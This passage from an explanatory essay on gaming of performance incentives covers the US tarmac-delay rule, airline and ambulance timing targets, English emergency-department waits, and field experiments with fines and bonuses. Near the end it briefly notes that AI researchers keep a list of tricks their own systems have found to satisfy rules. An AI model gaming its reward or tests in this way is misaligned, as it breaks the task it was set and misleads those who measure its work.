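In February 2007 a snowstorm trapped passengers in parked aircraft at New York's JFK airport for up to seven hours, often without food. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) responded with a rule that took effect on 29 April 2010. Airlines may not hold passengers on a domestic flight on the tarmac for more than three hours without letting them off, unless safety, security or air traffic control requires it. The fine could reach $27,500 per passenger, or $2.75 million for a flight carrying 100 passengers.

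An airline that cancels a flight before passengers have spent three hours in the parked aircraft owes no fine, much as in the story of the train fine. The cases differ because the airline rule is meant to spare people from being shut in a parked aircraft, and a cancellation does spare them. But it also gets them home later, which the rule does not count.

The rule succeeded by its own measure. In *Airline Passenger Protections* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 693 tarmac delays of more than three hours in the year before the rule and 20 in the year after. Long waits had already fallen since 2007, partly because airlines flew less in the recession, but the fall after the rule was steeper.

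GAO then compared cancellations from May to September in 2009 and 2010. Airlines scheduled about 2.76 million flights in each period, and cancellations rose from 28,464 to 33,532. GAO used a statistical method called regression to adjust for the weather at both airports, the airline and the details of each flight. The last column below gives the adjusted odds of cancellation (cancelled flights divided by flights that went ahead) in 2010 as a multiple of the odds in 2009.

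| When the airline cancelled | Share cancelled, 2009 | Share cancelled, 2010 | Adjusted odds, 2010 relative to 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before leaving the gate | 0.98% | 1.16% | 1.24 |
| After 1 to 60 minutes on the tarmac | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.31 |
| After 61 to 120 minutes | 1.16% | 2.23% | 2.14 |
| After 121 to 180 minutes | 6.19% | 17.34% | 3.59 |

The large multiples at the bottom concern very few flights. Of the 5,068 extra cancellations, 4,824 were flights that never left the gate. This fits what airline officials told GAO, that they now cancelled more flights in advance when bad weather made long waits likely. One official put the increase at their airline at 10%.

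GAO acknowledged a weakness in its models. They use the year as a stand-in for the rule, so their estimates of the rule's effect include the effects of any other changes between the two summers that the models left out. Cancellations were unusually rare in 2009, at 1.39% of flights for the whole year, compared with 2.16% in 2007, so some of the rise in 2010 may have been a return to normal.

DOT maintained that the rule had caused few, if any, extra cancellations. It found that airlines had cancelled only six more flights after two hours or more on the tarmac from May to October 2010 than in the same months of 2009. But far fewer flights were waiting that long. By GAO's count, airlines cancelled 220 of 2,804 such flights from May to September 2009 and 225 of 1,266 in the same months of 2010, a rise from 8% to 18%. DOT's count also left out flights cancelled at the gate.

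### Airlines and routes with more to fear

A better comparison needs some flights that the rule hardly affected. Fukui and Nagata (2014), in *Flight cancellation as a reaction to the tarmac delay rule*, compared airlines that DOT had investigated for long tarmac delays with airlines it had not. From May 2008 to April 2012, the investigated airlines cancelled more flights and held more at the gate, apparently to avoid another violation. Fukui and Nagata estimated that pre-emptive cancellations affected about 308,900 passengers in 2011, and that the side effects lasted at least two years after an investigation. However, DOT did not choose which airlines to investigate at random, and an airline with many flights at a congested airport is more likely both to be investigated and to cancel flights.

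The airlines expected fines far larger than the ones DOT imposed. In the first year DOT cleared 11 of the 20 long delays, issued warnings for four and was still investigating the other five. By January 2015 it had imposed $5.24 million in fines, and its largest penalty was $1.6 million for 16 Southwest flights, or $100,000 a flight. DOT officials told GAO that airlines were nonetheless planning for the maximum of $27,500 per passenger. The strength of an incentive depends on the penalty the operator expects, and here a vague maximum raised that expectation.

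The longest study came from DOT's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General. *Effects of the Tarmac Delay Rule on Flight Cancellations and Delays* (2016) covers late 2005 to the end of 2014. The office's economists sorted flights by airline and route, according to how often they had long tarmac delays before the rule. The rule gave airlines little reason to change how they handled flights that had rarely had such delays, so the economists could use those flights to estimate how weather, congestion and the economy affected cancellations in general.

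The economists checked the result with a synthetic control. They weighted the less exposed flights to match the past cancellations of the most exposed tenth as closely as possible, then used this comparison group to estimate how many flights in that tenth would have been cancelled without the rule.

Under both methods, cancellations rose above the expected level from May 2010 to April 2013, and then the excess disappeared. Among the tenth of flights that had most often waited two hours or more, the rule added 0.56 percentage points to a cancellation rate of about 3.4%. This meant seven more cancelled flights a day, or roughly 7,700 over the three years.

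The rise in cancellations is easier to interpret than its disappearance. The inspector general's office noted that airlines were gradually cutting flights on the routes with the worst delays, which would lower average cancellation rates there anyway. That decline could mask a lasting effect of the rule. Alternatively, airlines may have learned to meet the limit without cancelling, or lighter traffic may have made it easier to meet.

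The same audit examined a study that DOT had commissioned, which found extra cancellations in the summer of 2011 but little or no effect in 2010 or 2012. The study attributed a cancellation to the rule only if the flight had already waited two hours, so it excluded flights that airlines cancelled in advance to avoid the wait. It also did not account for weather. When new research criticised the rule, DOT cited this study to defend it (Fortune, 2016). Nine months later, DOT's own auditors judged the study unreliable as a basis for policy.

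### Minutes saved on the tarmac and minutes lost elsewhere

The research that DOT was answering measured passengers' delay directly. When a flight is cancelled, its passengers' delay depends on when the next flight with an empty seat leaves. Marketplace (2010) quoted an early estimate by the consultant Joshua Marks that airlines were cancelling four flights for every long tarmac delay they avoided, and that passengers on the cancelled flights would arrive 17 hours late on average. Marks had one month of data, and another analyst called the estimate premature.

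*Tarmac Delay Policies*, by Yan, Vaze and colleagues, simulates what would have happened in 2007, the worst recent year for long waits, if airlines had cancelled every flight that waited three hours or more before taking off. These flights had carried 156,470 people. The simulation moved later departures into the free take-off slots and rebooked the passengers one by one on the next flights with room. If it found no acceptable seat, it assigned a delay of 8 hours to passengers stranded in the daytime and 16 hours to those stranded in the evening.

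The average delay of these passengers rose by about five and a half hours, from 283 minutes to 617. Including the smaller effect on everyone else, total delay grew by 57.3 million passenger-minutes.

The time saved on the tarmac depends on when the aircraft would have gone back to the gate. If each had returned after 90 minutes, passengers would have spent 19.3 million fewer minutes on the tarmac:

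57.3 ÷ 19.3 ≈ 3 minutes of added delay for each tarmac minute saved

If the flights had never left the gate, the ratio would be 1.7, and if they had returned at exactly three hours, it would be 11. At the middle figure, the rule is worthwhile only if passengers would arrive three minutes later to avoid one minute in a parked aircraft. Some people would accept that. FlyersRights, the campaign group that had pushed for the rule, called the research flawed and said that passengers supported the three-hour limit. Yan and colleagues measured only time, not how much passengers dislike being trapped.

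Their simulation overstates cancellations by cancelling every long-delayed flight, when some aircraft would have gone back to the gate, let people off and left again. It also understates them by leaving out flights that airlines cancelled in advance and that would never have waited three hours. Fukui and Nagata's figure of 308,900 passengers for 2011 is almost twice the number on all the three-hour flights of 2007, so the second error may well be the larger.

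Yan and colleagues also tested other rules, including a limit of three and a half hours that applied only to flights due to leave before 5 pm. That limit would have added less than half a minute of delay for each minute saved on the tarmac. Evening passengers lose the most from a cancellation because they often have to wait until morning. Yan and colleagues also suggested that an airline should meet the limit if the plane starts back to the gate in time, instead of having to let passengers off by then.

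### The tarmac rule since 2016

Congress made that last change in 2016, and DOT wrote it into its regulations from June 2021. The department's definition of "begin to return", explained in the Federal Register (2021), is a good example of a rule written to prevent gaming. Airline associations wanted the return to begin when someone decided to go back. DOT refused because the time of a decision would be hard to check and the aircraft might sit still afterwards. In areas that the airline controls, the return begins when the pilot starts moving the aircraft towards the gate. Elsewhere, it begins when the crew asks the control tower for permission to return. The return counts only if passengers get a chance to leave the aircraft.

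An airline can therefore now obey the rule while its passengers wait more than three hours, and the yearly count of long delays is no longer a count of possible violations. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Domestic Tarmac Times by Year, Partial Year or Month* lists 202 domestic delays of over three hours in 2018 and 645 in the first eleven months of 2025. Of the 645, 254 ended in cancellation and 208 were flights that went back to the gate and left again. Only 18 waited more than three hours and then took off, compared with more than 500 in 2009.

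The figure for all of 2025 was 708, according to a report covered by MyNewsLA, compared with 693 in the year before the rule. FlyersRights had complained that long delays increased once DOT began applying the looser standard in 2016. The yearly counts are consistent with that, but they also reflect weather and traffic, so they don't isolate the effect of the 2016 change.

The maximum fine has been $75,000 per violation since May 2024, according to PolicyRisk's *DOT Beefs Up Rules Against Airline Passenger Ripoffs* (2026). In January 2026 DOT proposed issuing warnings before pursuing penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Aims to Ease Enforcement of Airline Consumer Protection Rules* (2026). Airlines must still send DOT a signed explanation of each long delay within 30 days.

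Fukui and two co-authors have since compared penalised and unpenalised carriers in severe weather to study whether the fines themselves deter airlines. According to their summary, Ehime University's *Are Penalties a Deterrent or a “Price”?*, improvements were modest and often temporary, and weaker where the fine was small relative to the airline's income. Long delays and cancellations increased at some airlines. Early results from their follow-up work suggest that waits of just under three hours may have become more common.

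### Flights that land 14 minutes late

A cluster of cases just inside a limit, which economists call bunching, is useful evidence because it can be detected without comparing years or airlines. The American airline ranking counts a flight as late if it arrives 15 or more minutes behind schedule. Suppose that 500 of an airline's flights arrive 12 minutes late, 480 arrive 13 minutes late, 420 arrive 16 minutes late and 400 arrive 17 minutes late. A smooth line through these numbers gives 460 flights at 14 minutes and 440 at 15. If the airline's record shows 520 and 380 instead, about 60 flights have moved from 15 minutes to 14. Storms and busy runways make flights late, but they would not cause a sudden drop between 14 and 15 minutes.

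*Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2015) found that some airlines, but not all, made targeted efforts to get flights in with just under 15 minutes of delay. According to Forbes's project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, this behaviour was correlated with whether an airline ran employee incentive schemes and whether it recorded delays by hand or automatically. Every airline faced the same public ranking, so the ranking alone did not produce the gaming. It appeared where an airline's internal arrangements gave staff a reason to care about the threshold or a chance to alter the figure.

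The two correlations point to different behaviour. A bonus may lead ground staff to hurry a flight that is due in 16 minutes late so that it arrives 14 minutes late, which saves its passengers two minutes. Any harm falls on another flight. If the same crew would otherwise have met an aircraft that was already 40 minutes late, its passengers wait longer, and the extra delay doesn't affect the airline's ranking. Where arrival times are recorded by hand, staff can simply write down 14 minutes for a flight that arrived 16 minutes late. This is falsification rather than gaming, and it saves the passengers no time. Bunching alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

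The correlations also don't prove that bonuses caused the bunching. Airlines chose their own bonus schemes and recording systems, and an airline that cared a lot about the ranking might also have pressed its staff in other ways.

Airlines can also improve their ranking by padding their schedules, as British rail operators could pad their timetables. Padding is difficult to measure even with a record of every flight, because flights also take longer when airports become more crowded, and an honest schedule would then lengthen too. A gradual lengthening across the whole industry is therefore weak evidence of gaming. In *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*, Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019) studied three airlines as they first became subject to the reporting requirement. Only airlines with more than a certain share of domestic revenue have to report, so an airline can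 cross the threshold while its runways and aircraft stay much the same. If its schedules suddenly lengthened at that point, congestion would be an unlikely explanation.

Padding schedules does less harm to travellers than cancelling flights does. It mainly harms people who use the punctuality ranking to choose an airline, because an airline with padded schedules can look more punctual than a faster competitor.

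### Four hours in an emergency department

In 2004 the English government required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It later lowered the target to 95%. According to the NBER paper *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, hospitals paid a financial penalty for missing the target and managers risked losing their jobs. These strong incentives on a crude measure distorted what doctors did.

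Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the bunching of departures just before the four-hour mark to estimate how much the target shortened waits. As a simplified example, suppose that without a target, 100 patients would leave in each ten-minute period between three and five hours after arrival. With the target, 400 leave in the last ten minutes before the four-hour mark, and only 50 in each of the six periods after it. The surplus before the mark and the shortfall after it are both 300, so staff probably had 300 patients leave earlier. On average, these patients left after about 3 hours 55 minutes instead of four and a half hours.

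Researchers can then compare the shifted patients' outcomes with those the smooth curve predicts. Gruber and colleagues found that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department and that doctors treated them more intensively. Deaths among these patients fell by 14%, even though doctors also admitted more of them to wards, which looks like gaming because admission stops the clock whether or not the patient needs a bed.

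The extra admissions might have caused the improvement, in which case the distortion itself would have helped patients. To test this, the researchers compared groups of patients with different levels of illness and hospital crowding. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, but groups with larger increases in admissions did not do correspondingly better. In a VoxEU article, the three conceded that this comparison does not prove causation, but they took it as strong evidence that shorter waits saved the lives.

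A study of more than 5 million English patients treated between 2016 and 2018, described in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased*, also found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. Crowded hospitals may be more dangerous for reasons besides the wait, so this association alone would not be persuasive, but it is more convincing alongside a study of waits shortened by the target.

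A measure can therefore be gamed and still do good. In Baker's model, a measure's value depends on whether the actions that raise it also serve the goal, and most ways of getting a patient out of an emergency department sooner involve treating the patient sooner. Admitting someone unnecessarily at 3 hours 55 minutes wastes a bed, but here the waste was small relative to the gain. In the first version of the study, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) concluded that the target reduced deaths cost-effectively "despite distorting medical decisions". A reader who had seen only the spike before four hours would probably have recommended abolishing the target.

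The result applies to patients near the threshold. It gives little information about someone who could have gone home after two hours but waited three and a half while staff dealt with patients closer to the limit. It also concerns a period when hospitals could nearly meet the target. When many patients miss the limit, the target gives staff no reason to see them before patients who have waited three hours, because treating someone who has already waited five can no longer improve the hospital's score.

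### Eight minutes for an ambulance

Ambulance services throughout the United Kingdom had a target of reaching 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. England included the target in a published star rating that damaged the reputation of services that missed it, while the other countries had no such system. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that only England met the target. The other countries missed it by so much that the English system would have rated them as failing.

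The target existed everywhere but worked only where failure had consequences. But England may have met it partly by altering records. Bevan and Hood report that inspectors found signs in about a third of ambulance services that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls declines unevenly as response times lengthen. The suspect records had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it, as if someone had recorded calls answered in the ninth minute as answered within eight.

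This cheating can probably raise a service's result by only a few percentage points. Suppose a service reaches 70% of its urgent calls within eight minutes and another 6% in the ninth. If it records all of the 6% as reached within eight minutes, its result rises to 76% and it meets the target. A service that reaches only 55% would still fall far short after the same change. Altering times near the threshold can therefore lift a service over the target, but it can't explain one country's 20-point lead over another.

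Ambulance services could also meet the eight-minute target without falsifying records, by sending a lone paramedic in a car. The target counted the arrival of "an emergency response", and a separate target allowed 19 minutes for a vehicle able to carry the patient, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017). A lone paramedic may save someone whose heart has stopped, but can do much less for a stroke patient. According to BBC News' *How scrapping targets could help ambulances*, a stroke patient needs to be in a specialist unit within about an hour, and it makes little difference whether a crew arrives in eight minutes or twelve.

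A Welsh review quoted in Senedd Research's *Achieving emergency ambulance response targets in Wales* found little clinical evidence for applying the eight-minute limit to all such calls. Wales then kept the limit only for the most obviously life-threatening cases, and Scotland introduced a similar system. In July 2017, England replaced its targets with standards that depend more closely on the patient's condition. English services have consistently missed the new standards since early 2021, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025).

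Both English targets produced a spike just inside the limit, but only the four-hour target has good evidence of a benefit to patients. The spike shows that people responded to the threshold, but finding out whether their response helped requires measuring an outcome that the target did not count, such as deaths.

### Gaming that leaves no spike

Staff who altered only the calls they needed to alter left a spike in recorded response times at eight minutes, but more careful cheating would not. If an ambulance service started its clock when the crew received the address instead of when the caller was connected, and this took a minute off every response time, there would be no spike at eight minutes and no gap after it. A service with 6% of its calls in the ninth minute would still gain six percentage points. Anyone comparing times before and after the target was introduced would wrongly conclude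 that it had made ambulances faster, and a comparison with a service in another country would make the error look like strong evidence.

Bevan and Hood describe hospitals that kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department, where the four-hour clock was not running, until staff were confident of dealing with them in time. They also report doctors' accounts of hospitals that drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. The emergency department's records would be accurate and would show shorter waits. The harm would appear in other records, as ambulances that were slow to return to duty and as postponed operations, and only a researcher who already suspected the practice would have reason to look there.

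## Field experiments with fines, bonuses and piece rates

Researchers who studied airlines and hospitals had to work with rules that governments imposed on almost everyone at once. In a field experiment, researchers introduce the incentive themselves among people going about their everyday activities. They randomly choose who faces it, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. They can also plan to measure outcomes the incentive doesn't cover, to see whether people neglect them.

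### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known of these experiments, reported in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), tested a fine for late parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at 4 pm, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the child. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late parents for four weeks and then chose six centres at random. The managers of those six announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were 10 or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later the managers withdrew the fine without explanation. The other four centres never had a fine.

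| Average number of late parents per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine continues | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The centres had about 34 children each, so the share of late pick-ups at the fined centres rose from roughly one in 21 to one in nine. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only ten centres. The six centres with the fine were the six where lateness rose most. If the fine had no effect, that would happen by chance about once in 210 times, because there are 210 ways to pick six centres out of ten.

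Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known explanation is that parents came to see the fine as a price. Before, they had thought the waiting teacher was doing them a favour, which they should not abuse. Once there was a fine, they felt free to buy as much extra time as they liked. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came after 4.30 pm, so the 10-shekel fine was about what a babysitter would have charged for the half hour.

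Suppose an extra half hour at work is worth 15 shekels to a parent, who would pay 20 to avoid the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting. Without a fine, the parent comes on time. If a 10-shekel fine adds to the guilt, the total penalty for being late is 30 and the parent still comes on time. If the fine replaces the guilt, the penalty is 10 and the parent comes late. The fine makes the parent late only if it removes most of the guilt.

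In a related experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some were also promised a small sum for each right answer. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per answer did worse than those offered nothing extra, which suggests that a very small payment can be worse than none.

Gneezy and Rustichini's other main explanation does not depend on guilt. The parents' contract did not say what would happen if they came late, so they may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. The fine gave them reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced. This explains more easily why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, because cancelling the fine would not bring back the fear of expulsion. The purchase explanation also assumes that people who start treating something as a commodity go on doing so. Gneezy and Rustichini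 conceded that their data could not rule out either explanation.

On both accounts, the parents paid the fine and late pick-ups increased, whereas the train operator cancels trains to escape its fine. The number of late pick-ups was close to what the managers cared about, so the measure was sound and nobody was gaming it. The fine never gave parents a financial reason to be late. It was a perverse incentive only in the sense that it removed something else that had discouraged lateness.

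A railway would have the day-care problem if an operator that had run trains on time out of professional pride began to treat a £1,000 fine as a fair price for a late one. Counting cancellations would not solve that problem. The government would need a larger fine or a way to preserve the operator's pride.

### Checking the day-care result

The economist Ariel Rubinstein found the story hard to believe. In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005), part of which is quoted in Bet On It's *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, he complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers. He also blamed economists who had publicised the result without scrutiny, one of whom had described the fine as a charge for each minute. It was actually flat, so the fine gave a parent who was already 10 minutes late no further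 reason to hurry, like the operator of a train that has already missed its 5-minute limit.

Gneezy and Rustichini then repeated the study with ten centres over 18 weeks, and this time the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a short note, they reported that lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine and did not fall when the fine ended. They now had records for each family, and the families that had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness most. That fits the purchase explanation, since those families presumably had most use for the extra time, but it also fits the other explanation, since they had most reason to fear expulsion. The repeat makes a fluke less likely, but it is weaker support than an independent replication because the same two researchers used the same design.

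Survey evidence suggests the opposite. Online respondents who imagined themselves as the parents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. But the guilt a parent feels towards a particular tired teacher may be hard to reproduce in a questionnaire.

A real fine also worked in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that runs 32 after-school centres and began fining late parents in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d’une sanction*). There was no comparison group, so something else may have contributed. Lateness was rare to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups.

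Deschamps and Pénin attribute the result to the fine's design. The town consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by pointing to the trouble that lateness caused staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town introduced all of this at once, so nobody can say which part mattered. The threat of exclusion is the most interesting difference from Haifa, where parents could take the fine as a sign that nothing worse would follow.

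### Faster work and more defects in Chinese factories

The day-care fine used a fairly good measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that people will neglect whatever a measure leaves out. Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested this prediction in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015) on 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, China, who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and parts for GPS devices.

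The managers counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of the products, and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item. After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering them, for about a day, a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard, and then the groups swapped. The bonus was worth about 40% of ordinary pay.

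Workers produced 16% more with the bonus than with the encouraging letter. The average defect rate, measured as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made, was 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, a rise of a third. After comparing each worker with their own earlier record, Hong and colleagues put the rise at 72%. That estimate needs a little caution because workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hours, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The researchers therefore added a tiny number to every rate, and say that its size did not affect the result.

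The workers therefore traded quality for quantity, but the factories still gained. Suppose a worker makes 100 units an hour without the bonus and 116 with it, and each unit has at most one defect. At the average defect rates without and with the bonus, good units rise from 98.8 to 114.1 an hour and bad ones from 1.20 to 1.86. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory loses only if a bad unit costs it more than about 23 good ones are worth. Poor packaging on a wall clock is unlikely to cost that much, but a fault in an alarm might.

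The effects of the bonus depended heavily on how workers were ordinarily paid. Among those on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% and nearly doubled the defect rate. Among those already paid by the piece, it raised output by about 4% and had no clear effect on defects. The published version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) also finds a statistically significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage.

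This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment. The researchers assigned the bonus by lot, but the factories had chosen their own wage systems, so other differences between the factories may explain some of the difference in results. The result also doesn't show that piece rates are harmless. In Hong and colleagues' model, a worker on a piece rate has already moved effort from quality to quantity, so a further bonus changes little.

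### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya, 50 of which they chose at random for a two-year prize scheme run by a Dutch charity. Teachers won prizes, from $26 bed linen to a $51 suit, if their school as a whole did well or improved on the government's district exams. The top prize was worth a little over 40% of a month's salary, and 24 of the 50 schools won something.

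A school could have raised its average by discouraging weak pupils from sitting the exam, so the charity's formula gave a mark of 15 to anyone who missed a paper, or zero if the paper was English. Counting a cancelled train as a failure prevents the same kind of gaming. The charity also counted only pupils who were enrolled when the scheme began, so schools could not gain by recruiting better ones.

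By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula. A standard deviation measures the spread of results, and a gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the middle of the class to just ahead of 54% of it. About two-thirds of the gain came from more pupils taking the exam. In round figures, 59% of pupils sat it and scored 38 on average, while an absent pupil counted as about 13 once English was included. The average on the formula was then

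0.59 × 38 + 0.41 × 13 ≈ 28

The scheme raised attendance at the exam by seven percentage points. Each extra pupil who sat the exam and did as well as the others added 25 marks, so the average rose by about 1.8 marks without anyone learning more. Higher scores among those who sat the exam added about one mark. The penalty stopped schools from keeping pupils away, but it did not reduce the dropout rate, which was the charity's other aim.

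Pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the government exam in the second year. On a separate exam that the charity set, with no prizes attached, the difference was close to zero. Teachers had offered more preparation sessions, but they were as likely as before to be absent and no more likely to set homework. Three-quarters of the teachers surveyed said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but pupils' reports did not support this. The teachers' accounts of how they responded to the incentive are therefore poor evidence, as the accounts of British rail controllers may have been.

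The main doubt is about the comparison between the two exams. The estimates are imprecise, and Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the gains is not itself statistically significant. The formats also differed, with the government exam almost all multiple choice and the charity's second-year exam mostly asking pupils to fill in blanks. Part of the gain on the government exam may have come from pupils learning not to leave multiple-choice questions unanswered, and prize schools did relatively better on the multiple-choice questions in the charity's English exam.

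The experiment found narrow gains but no sign that pupils learned less of anything else. This result is milder than the multitask model's worst case, in which people abandon unrewarded work.

### Indian bonuses that helped other subjects

A larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a better result. It covered 500 government-run rural schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), a Marginal Revolution blog post about an early version of the study. Some schools paid bonuses to individual teachers and others to the whole staff. Two other groups of schools received a cash grant or an extra teacher instead, so the researchers could compare bonuses with other ways of spending the money. The bonuses depended on how much pupils' scores improved in independently run tests and averaged 3% of annual pay, according to *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*,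 an early draft.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found gains of 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language after two years. Pupils did better on questions that tested understanding as well as on mechanical ones, and also improved in subjects that earned no bonus, which the researchers took as a sign of real learning. The bonuses also raised scores more than the grants and extra teachers, which cost about the same.

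Glewwe and colleagues, who compared the two trials, questioned this reading. Indian teachers, like the Kenyan ones, had offered more exam preparation without coming to school more often. Some of the unfamiliar questions and those in other subjects were multiple choice, so pupils may have carried over their exam technique. The gains lasted at least as long as the bonuses. Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, reported that pupils taught under the individual bonuses for all five years of primary school were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language. But these were the rewarded subjects, and five years of drilling would also raise scores in them, so exam technique might still explain the gains.

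### Why unrewarded work suffers in some trials and not others

Differences between the tests probably explain part of the contrast between Kenya and India. The Indian tests included questions designed to measure understanding, in an unfamiliar format, so drilling was a less effective way to earn the bonus. In Baker's terms, the angle between the measure and the goal was smaller. Progress in a rewarded subject may also help pupils in an unrewarded one, and vice versa, since a child who reads better can understand more of a science textbook.

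The Indian incentive was also stronger. The Kenyan prizes averaged about a third of a month's salary for the winners, and roughly 15% once losing schools are included. The average Indian bonus was 36% of a month's pay, and some teachers earned it through their own pupils' results instead of the school's average. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a weak incentive may lead teachers to take only easy actions that raise the score, while a stronger one may make it worthwhile to teach better. Most of the theory predicts that a stronger incentive on a poor measure does more harm, so their suggestion would hold only where better teaching is a good way to raise the score. The two trials differ in too many other ways to test the idea.

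It also matters whether time spent on one task is taken from another. A factory worker can make more clocks by spending less time checking each one, which lowers quality. Kenyan teachers were absent from school about a fifth of the time, and preparation sessions took place outside normal lessons, so they could do more for the exam without doing less of anything else, much as the imaginary train operator could first spend its idle money.

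Whether quality falls may depend most on whether people expect their work to be checked. Hong and colleagues point out that in most earlier studies that found no loss of quality, workers knew that their employer could see the quality of their work. One of those studies tested a bonus for output in one of the same Chinese factories, on tasks where managers could see the quality, and quality did not fall. When an economics journal paid its referees to meet a deadline, their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, stayed as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

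Employers can also make workers bear the cost of poor quality. Hong and colleagues cite a firm that paid workers for each car windscreen they fitted but made them replace any defective ones at their own expense. A railway contract that charges the operator for cancellations works in a similar way.

A piece rate can even raise quality if workers take it as evidence that someone is checking their work. For *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (2012), Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues ran laboratory and field experiments in which workers did not know how well their employer could monitor them. Piece rates led to more and better work than fixed wages did. They argue that paying by the piece would be foolish for an employer who could not judge the quality of the work, so workers offered a piece rate infer that their employer can.

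For example, suppose careless work saves a worker £5 of effort, and an employer who catches it withholds £20. A worker on a fixed wage who sees a 10% chance of being caught expects to lose £2, and so works carelessly. If the offer of a piece rate leads the same worker to raise that estimate to 50%, the expected loss is £10, and the worker takes care. The main doubt is how long this effect would last. Temporary workers have to guess how closely an employer checks, whereas the Chinese workers knew from experience that inspections were rare and that nobody traced a defect to its maker. They could have learned little new about monitoring from a bonus.

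The same reasoning fits the day-care centres, with the opposite result. Parents inferred from a small fine that the managers were lenient, while workers inferred from a piece rate that the employer was strict. Both groups responded to what the incentive suggested about the person who set it, as well as to the money. Baker's formulas for the best payment don't include this effect.

A short trial can also miss gaming that takes time to learn. Lateness in Haifa took about a month to reach its new level. In Kenya, some teachers realised only at the first prize ceremony that they had lost a prize because pupils missed the exam. The gain in formula scores then grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second. The Chinese bonus lasted about a day, so workers could speed up but had little time to find a loophole.

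## Collected examples and how far they can be trusted

Many of the best-known cases of gaming come from collections of examples rather than field experiments. Textbooks and websites gather cases of perverse incentives, and AI researchers keep a list of tricks their own systems have found. The cases differ in how people or systems satisfied the rule, and even more in how well they are documented.

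### Four ways to satisfy a rule

Some people remove events from the count, as railways can do by cancelling late trains.

Some companies game a reward by making more of whatever earns it. In 2005 a United Nations scheme began giving companies carbon credits, which they could sell, for destroying gases that warm the climate. The scheme set its prices by the damage each gas could do, and one of the highest was for HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant called HCFC-22. Companies made more refrigerant to have more waste gas to destroy.

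Suppose a factory loses $50 on every extra tonne of refrigerant it sells, and each tonne leaves 30 kg of waste gas. If the credits bring in $10 for every kilogram destroyed, the factory earns $300 − $50 = $250 on a tonne that nobody needed. Making more is profitable whenever the reward for one more unit exceeds the cost of producing it. The actual extra output also lowered the refrigerant's price, which gave buyers a reason to keep using it despite its harm. The European Union suspended the credits in 2013.

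Northern Ireland's subsidy for renewable heating also paid more than the fuel cost, so businesses could profit by heating empty buildings. The scandal brought down the region's government in 2017. A government can prevent this by paying less than a unit costs to make, or by paying only for the quantity that existed before the scheme began, as the charity in the Kenyan experiment did when it counted only pupils who had already enrolled.

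In 2025 Amazon introduced an "AI Token Consumption Leaderboard", which ranked software developers by how many tokens (the chunks of text that an AI model reads and writes) they used. Amazon reportedly also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Employees described intense pressure to climb the rankings, and many ran trivial or unnecessary tasks through an internal AI agent called MeshClaw, a practice they called "tokenmaxxing".

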